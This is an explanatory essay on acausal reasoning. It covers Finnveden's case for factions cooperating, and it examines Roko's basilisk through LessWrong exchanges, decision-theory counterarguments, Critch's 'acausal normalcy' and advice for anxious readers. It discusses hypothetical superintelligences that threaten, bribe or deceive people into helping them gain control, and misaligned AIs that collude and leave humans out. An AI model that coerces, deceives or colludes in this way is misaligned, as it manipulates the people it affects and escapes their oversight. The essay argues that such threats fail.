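### What it implies for struggles over influence

Finnveden considers a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both factions value, such as preventing a disaster. Fighting is zero-sum on the supporter's own planet. But a supporter of B probably faces the same choice somewhere else, and if the two reason alike, one's decision to stop fighting is evidence that the other will stop too. Faction A then loses some influence on the first supporter's planet but gains some where the second supporter lives.

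The size of this effect depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose each supporter can either move one unit of influence from the rival faction to their own, or produce a benefit worth g units to both. Suppose also that equally many planets have supporters of each faction in this position. Let r be how much evidence the choice gives about the rival's supporters, compared with supporters of one's own faction. For A, working on the common benefit is better if

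g + r × (1 + g) > 1, or g > (1 − r) / (1 + r).

| Relative strength of the evidence, r | Smallest common benefit worth choosing, g |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |

If r is 1, the two factions' efforts cancel out across the universe, and any common benefit is better than fighting. Finnveden guesses that r is at least 0.1, meaning that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If r is exactly 0.1, the effect is modest, since a common benefit must still be worth at least 82% of the influence given up.

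*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* is more sceptical, arguing that the agents whose choices match ours either share most of our values, leaving little to trade, or have values we can hardly predict. Someone trying to help the second group might easily give up something valuable and get nothing in return.

Finnveden thinks the argument for caring less about who wins is sound but makes little practical difference today. When AI companies compete, or the United States and China do, he is more concerned with which side is likelier to cause a catastrophe along the way, because these are not mainly contests between different visions for the whole universe. He also considers cooperation between humans and misaligned AIs more speculative than cooperation with aliens, because the AIs' minds probably differ more from ours.

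Two superintelligences might be more like each other than either is like a human, even if one wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks. If both came to make decisions the same way, r could be close to 1. Each would then have reason to give up a fight that its counterpart elsewhere would also give up, as long as it cared about paperclips or thumbtacks in places it could never reach.

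## Whether rival incentives cancel demands on people today

People alive now will decide which AIs to build, so a possible future AI might have reason to want their help. An idea called Roko's basilisk holds that such an AI could influence people today by what it would later do to them. A common reply is that many different AIs could make demands for help, and that these demands cancel out because each AI can gain only at the others' expense.

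Roko's basilisk comes from a July 2010 post by a LessWrong user called Roko. He imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wished people had created it sooner. He argued that if people expected it to punish those who knew this and did not help, they would feel pressure to help, so the AI would have a motive to adopt that policy. Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. The name refers to the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance, and reflects the claim that merely hearing the argument puts a person at risk.

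LessWrong's users mostly rejected the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The deletion and ban made the argument famous and led outsiders to assume that the site's users believed it. Yudkowsky later said he had thought Roko was wrong but saw no benefit to anyone in spreading such ideas.

### The many-AIs objection

Roko's argument involves only one AI. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) both want people's help. Someone who raises A's chance of control may lower B's, depending on the diversion ratio (the fraction of A's gain that comes from B). If so, B has a reason to discourage the help that A wants, and a person who considers both AIs has no clear instruction to follow.

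A LessWrong commenter extended the objection by imagining that the AIs bid for human help. An AI that only made threats would lose supporters to one that also offered a reward, and that AI would lose them to one that offered the same reward for less help. The winning bidder would ask for almost nothing. If people disliked seeing others harmed, it would make no threats either. Another commenter replied that an AI need not keep its promises, so the best liar might win. That reply undermines the conclusion that the winner would demand little and threaten no one, but it also weakens Roko's argument, because people who can't tell which promises an AI would keep can't tell which threats it would carry out.

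### The exchange on LessWrong

A worried user asked for one clear reason to dismiss such demands, and argued that a future AI would at least want people to help bring it into existence. The respondent answered that there are many possible AIs and that "making one more likely makes another less likely", so people can't use the user's argument to decide which one to help.

The questioner then suggested that similar AIs might count as one. A person who loses a single brain cell still feels like the same person, and a superintelligence might likewise regard a slightly different version of itself as itself. The respondent replied that if people can change an AI only slightly, it has no reason to threaten them. The questioner thought that even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a universe could matter to it. The respondent answered that the change would then matter just as much to whichever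 AI lost that chance.

A and its close variants would have a value overlap of nearly 1, so they would have little to fight over and could share a single demand for help. But the group could still gain only at the expense of others, such as B or a human-friendly AI, so treating similar AIs as one reduces the number of rivals but doesn't end the rivalry.

The questioner then proposed a much larger group, in which all the AIs that don't share human values might agree to outbid the few that do. The respondent saw no reason to consider them natural allies, since they probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs that value people. Human-friendly AIs might be the largest single group, because successful attempts to give an AI human values all aim for roughly the same values, while failures could produce an enormous range of goals. If success has a 30% chance and the other 70%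 is divided equally among 100 unrelated goals, each of those goals has a 0.7% chance, so human-friendly values are about 43 times as likely as any one of them.

The respondent offered this only as a guess, and the questioner objected that AIs built on Earth would come from similar processes and so might have similar goals. If the failures led to only two goals, each would have a 35% chance, and human-friendly values would no longer be the largest group. AIs with unrelated goals can also gain from an alliance, as A and B did when they captured a third AI's computers. If someone's help shifted one percentage point of probability from human-friendly AIs to A and B equally, each would gain half a point. But each would prefer the whole point, and they would have to settle the split while unable to communicate.

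In a later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), the questioner argues that agents able to compete acausally could also cooperate acausally, and would benefit more from cooperating. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that rivalry makes cooperation impossible, but it doesn't settle what the AIs would cooperate on. The respondent had suggested that they might agree on a general norm against extortion, because carrying out threats leaves some agents worse off than necessary.

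The questioner also thought that the simplest version of the idea might be the most influential because so many people have heard of it. It could be a Schelling point, an option people choose without communicating because it stands out. The respondent answered that what stands out to people who know little about future AI hardly affects which AI they build. The questioner accepted this but thought that what stands out to them might still affect how that AI behaved. However, a Schelling point is useful to people who want to coordinate. Two friends separated in a city will both look for an obvious meeting place, but someone avoiding an extortionist has no reason to go there.

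### Why opposed demands need not cancel

The arithmetic is the same for rewards as for threats, and rewards are a more pleasant example. Suppose A has a 60% chance of control and B has 40%, and each would pay $100 to anyone who had helped it. Ignoring the tiny effect of one person's help on the odds, helping A is worth $60 on average and helping B is worth $40. Someone who believed both promises would therefore prefer to help A. The offers would cancel only if

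p(A) × R(A) = p(B) × R(B),

where R is the reward each AI would pay. B would have to offer $150.

The contest between A and B is exactly zero-sum here, but that doesn't determine how much either would reward people for helping. If B followed causal decision theory, for example, it would see no point in rewarding people for help they had already given.

With more AIs, a larger share of their demands cancels out. If 10,000 equally weighted demands each pointed in one of two directions at random, the surplus in one direction would typically be about 100, or 1% of the total. That is still not zero, and one demand with far more weight than the others could outweigh them all.

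*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, another LessWrong discussion, includes a more cautious version of the objection. Perhaps half of the distant agents that someone might imagine would want the opposite of what the other half want, and nobody can work out which half is more likely to exist. Someone with no information might reasonably treat the two halves as equally likely, but even weak evidence would upset that balance. As a comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out, acausal reasoning multiplies a small piece of evidence across a possibly infinite multiverse. Having many possible AIs to consider is a good reason to distrust any particular demand, but it doesn't guarantee that the demands cancel out.

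### Reasons that do not depend on cancellation

The case for ignoring such demands would hold even if only one AI were possible. By the time it existed, people would already have helped it or not. Punishing those who hadn't would use up resources without changing the past, so an AI following causal decision theory would have no reason to do it. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 explanation, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon quotes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023).

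An updateless AI could in principle carry out a threat as part of a policy, just as an updateless agent pays Omega after losing the coin toss. But Omega's game works because Omega predicts the player accurately, and here a person would have to predict the AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. The AI would most like people to believe the threat while using no resources to carry it out.

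Let r be how much likelier a person is to help if the AI would really carry out its threat than if it is bluffing. If the person's help is worth G to the AI and punishment costs it c, a policy of real threats can be better than bluffing only if

r × G > c.

Someone who can't tell the difference behaves the same way in both cases, so r is 0. The left side is then 0 however large G is, even if G is a share of the whole universe.

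A rough idea of the AI's reasoning, which the questioner worried might be enough, doesn't show whether the AI would threaten people or bluff, because it suggests that the AI could do either. Yudkowsky believed that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to make themselves a suitable target even if they tried. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as modelling it, and would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to model one. A commenter in *Is acausal extortion possible* likewise calls the barriers to knowledge "severe", since people don't even know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. Worrying about the idea for a long time doesn't remove these barriers, because it provides no information about what a particular AI would do.

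People can also refuse to act on such threats. An AI gains nothing by threatening someone it predicts will refuse, and if it can't predict what they will do, it can't reliably influence them with a threat. Giving in would reward whoever makes threats. A person can adopt this policy at any time, without having promised anything beforehand, and still accept trades that benefit both sides. Decision theorists have not yet worked out a formal rule that accepts every good trade and resists all blackmail, but people can refuse an imagined demand without one.

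*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* observes that LessWrong's users agree that the idea fails but disagree about why. This disagreement is less worrying than it may sound, because the reasons are compatible and people can emphasise different ones without weakening the rest. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can rely on the fact that punishment doesn't change the past, while someone who prefers an updateless theory can rely on people's inability to model the AI and on the policy of refusal.

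The argument from human limitations might not apply to AIs. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion probably doesn't work on humans but worried about what would happen once people develop advanced AI. Two superintelligences might predict each other well enough for threats between them to matter. Decision theorists haven't settled whether they could also protect themselves by refusing.

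### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch thinks that stories like Roko's are misleading about how distant agents would deal with one another. In these stories, two civilisations simulate each other, including each other's simulations, and reach a private deal. In an essay quoted by Raemon, Critch argues that writing short proofs about what other agents would agree to would take far less computation than these simulations. He also argues that an agent would do better to produce something that many others value than to look for one partner at a time, and that agents could agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. He calls the resulting standards "acausal normalcy".

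He uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning doesn't have to go on forever. Let x mean that everyone follows a norm, and let ☐x mean that someone can prove x. Suppose we can prove that

☐(☐x → x) → x.

In words, everyone follows the norm if there is a proof that provable compliance leads to actual compliance. We can then prove x itself.

1. By ordinary logic, x implies (☐x → x).
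2. Anyone who can prove x can therefore also prove (☐x → x), so ☐x implies ☐(☐x → x).
3. By the assumption, ☐(☐x → x) implies x. Combining this with the previous step gives ☐x → x.
4. We have now proved ☐x → x, so ☐(☐x → x) is true.
5. By the assumption again, x is true.

The agents still need to know enough about one another's rules to prove the starting assumption. Raemon doubts that humans can take part in such agreements yet, and compares humanity to a child in a room of adults who have their own norms and laws. Some of the adults are friendly and others are not.

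Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask what reflective beings could broadly agree on. He expects respect for boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes, to be a common norm. Extortion would be hard to reconcile with that norm. But he doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, so he doesn't regard the norms as a solution to AI safety.

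All of this is speculative, because nobody has observed a society of such agents. Superintelligences might also protect one another and leave humans out, as the questioner feared. But if they do so because humans can't reason accurately about superintelligences, the same limitation makes humans poor targets for acausal threats.

### Advice for people distressed by the idea

According to Raemon, LessWrong's moderators get a new user about once a month who is frightened by Roko's basilisk or something like it. Explanations rarely satisfy these users, because they soon think of an exception that nobody has addressed. Raemon suspects that many are caught in a loop where thinking about the subject feeds the anxiety, and recommends finding something else to think about instead of trying to settle every detail. Worrying about acausal threats is a waste of time if they don't work on people, and even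 if there were some rare exception, dwelling on it would presumably do more harm than good.

Raemon suggests getting enough sleep and exercise, eating well and spending time with friends. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk. It may also help to talk seriously with a friend about the worry once or twice, preferably in person or by video, to understand it well enough to move on. A therapist could help too, and anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts should consider asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. Raemon guesses that this is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. Raemon admits to not having seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, but knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion, and who spend their time on ordinary things such as their jobs, hiking and making music.
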